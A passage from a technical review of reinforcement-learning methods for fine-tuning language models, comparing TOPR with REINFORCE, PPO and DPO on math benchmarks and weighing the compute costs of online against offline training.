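For correct answers, TOPR is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For incorrect answers, it reduces their probability less strongly as the model becomes less likely to produce them, which keeps the objective bounded. TOPR has no KL penalty and no Z(x), so unlike the squared regressions, it has no finite target for each response's log-ratio. It also requires μ(y|x), so it best suits data generated by an earlier version of the model.

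The experiments trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH). The starting model wrote 16 or 32 solutions to each problem, and training made one pass through them. On GSM8K, uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into mostly unreadable answers. PPO made little progress, because its clipping removes the gradient once a response's probability has moved about 20% in the desired direction. DPO improved steadily but finished well behind TOPR. Training only on correct answers was stable but worse than TOPR, which almost doubled the starting model's accuracy on MATH.

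Accuracy depended heavily on the balance between correct and incorrect answers. It was highest when correct answers had between 10% and 20% of the total weight, whether the imbalance came from the data or from subtracting a constant c from every reward. For example, if half the answers are correct, c = 0.8 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into 0.2 and −1.8, which gives correct answers 10% of the total weight.

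The evidence for TOPR's way of truncating the importance ratio is less clear. Using the full ratio worked just as well under the default limit on gradient size. It harmed the model only when the limit was a hundred times looser and 60% of the examples were incorrect, and TOPR still improved the model then. Truncating the ratio for both correct and incorrect answers gave a slightly higher peak accuracy, but failed when correct answers had very little weight. TOPR's main benefit is therefore that it works in a wider range of settings.

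Several rounds of training with new samples raised accuracy further. On GSM8K, accuracy reached 75.4% with random selection from the new samples. It reached 79.6% when the dataset kept only the first correct solution to each problem and the rest was filled with incorrect ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* compares methods on old data and has no fully online run, so it can't show how much of the online advantage TOPR recovers. It also tests only math problems whose solutions can be checked. With a reward model's continuous scores, the developer would have to choose which score counts as zero, and the sensitivity to c suggests that this choice would affect the results.

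### What the extra generation costs

None of the three comparisons between offline and online or iterative training holds compute equal. Tang and colleagues matched KL divergence and deliberately left compute out of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of prompts, but their iterative runs took nearly three times as long as offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation in each single-task run, but they don't report running times or claim that the methods used the same amount of compute. The three comparisons show what online training can add, but not whether the same resources would have produced a better offline model.

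Online training can require generating many more responses than offline training. With eight responses per prompt, 1,500 online updates on batches of 32 prompts require 384,000 responses, while sampling offline once for each of 1,000 prompts requires 8,000. QRPO's Magpie-Air runs needed about 98,000 reference responses. Developers can also reuse offline samples and scores for every run in a hyperparameter search. To try nine settings, they generate and score the offline responses once, whereas nine online runs each have to generate their own.

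Using the saved compute for more passes through the same data is unlikely to close the gap. The best QRPO chat models on Llama peaked well before the end of a single pass. Refreshing the responses seems a better use of the compute, especially for checkable tasks. In the mathematics experiment, a refresh every 100 updates covered about 6,400 prompts, and the generating model could answer all of them in parallel without waiting for new weights. This helps most when responses are long or vary widely in length, since training can continue while the slowest ones finish.

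Chat training needed fresh responses every 5 or 10 updates in the one experiment that tested refreshing them, which leaves much less room for generating responses ahead of time. That experiment used DPO on a small set of prompts, and a pointwise method with a larger set might tolerate longer intervals. A developer could check by scoring new responses from the partly trained model. If their average reward has stopped rising while the training loss is still falling, the old responses are probably limiting further improvement.
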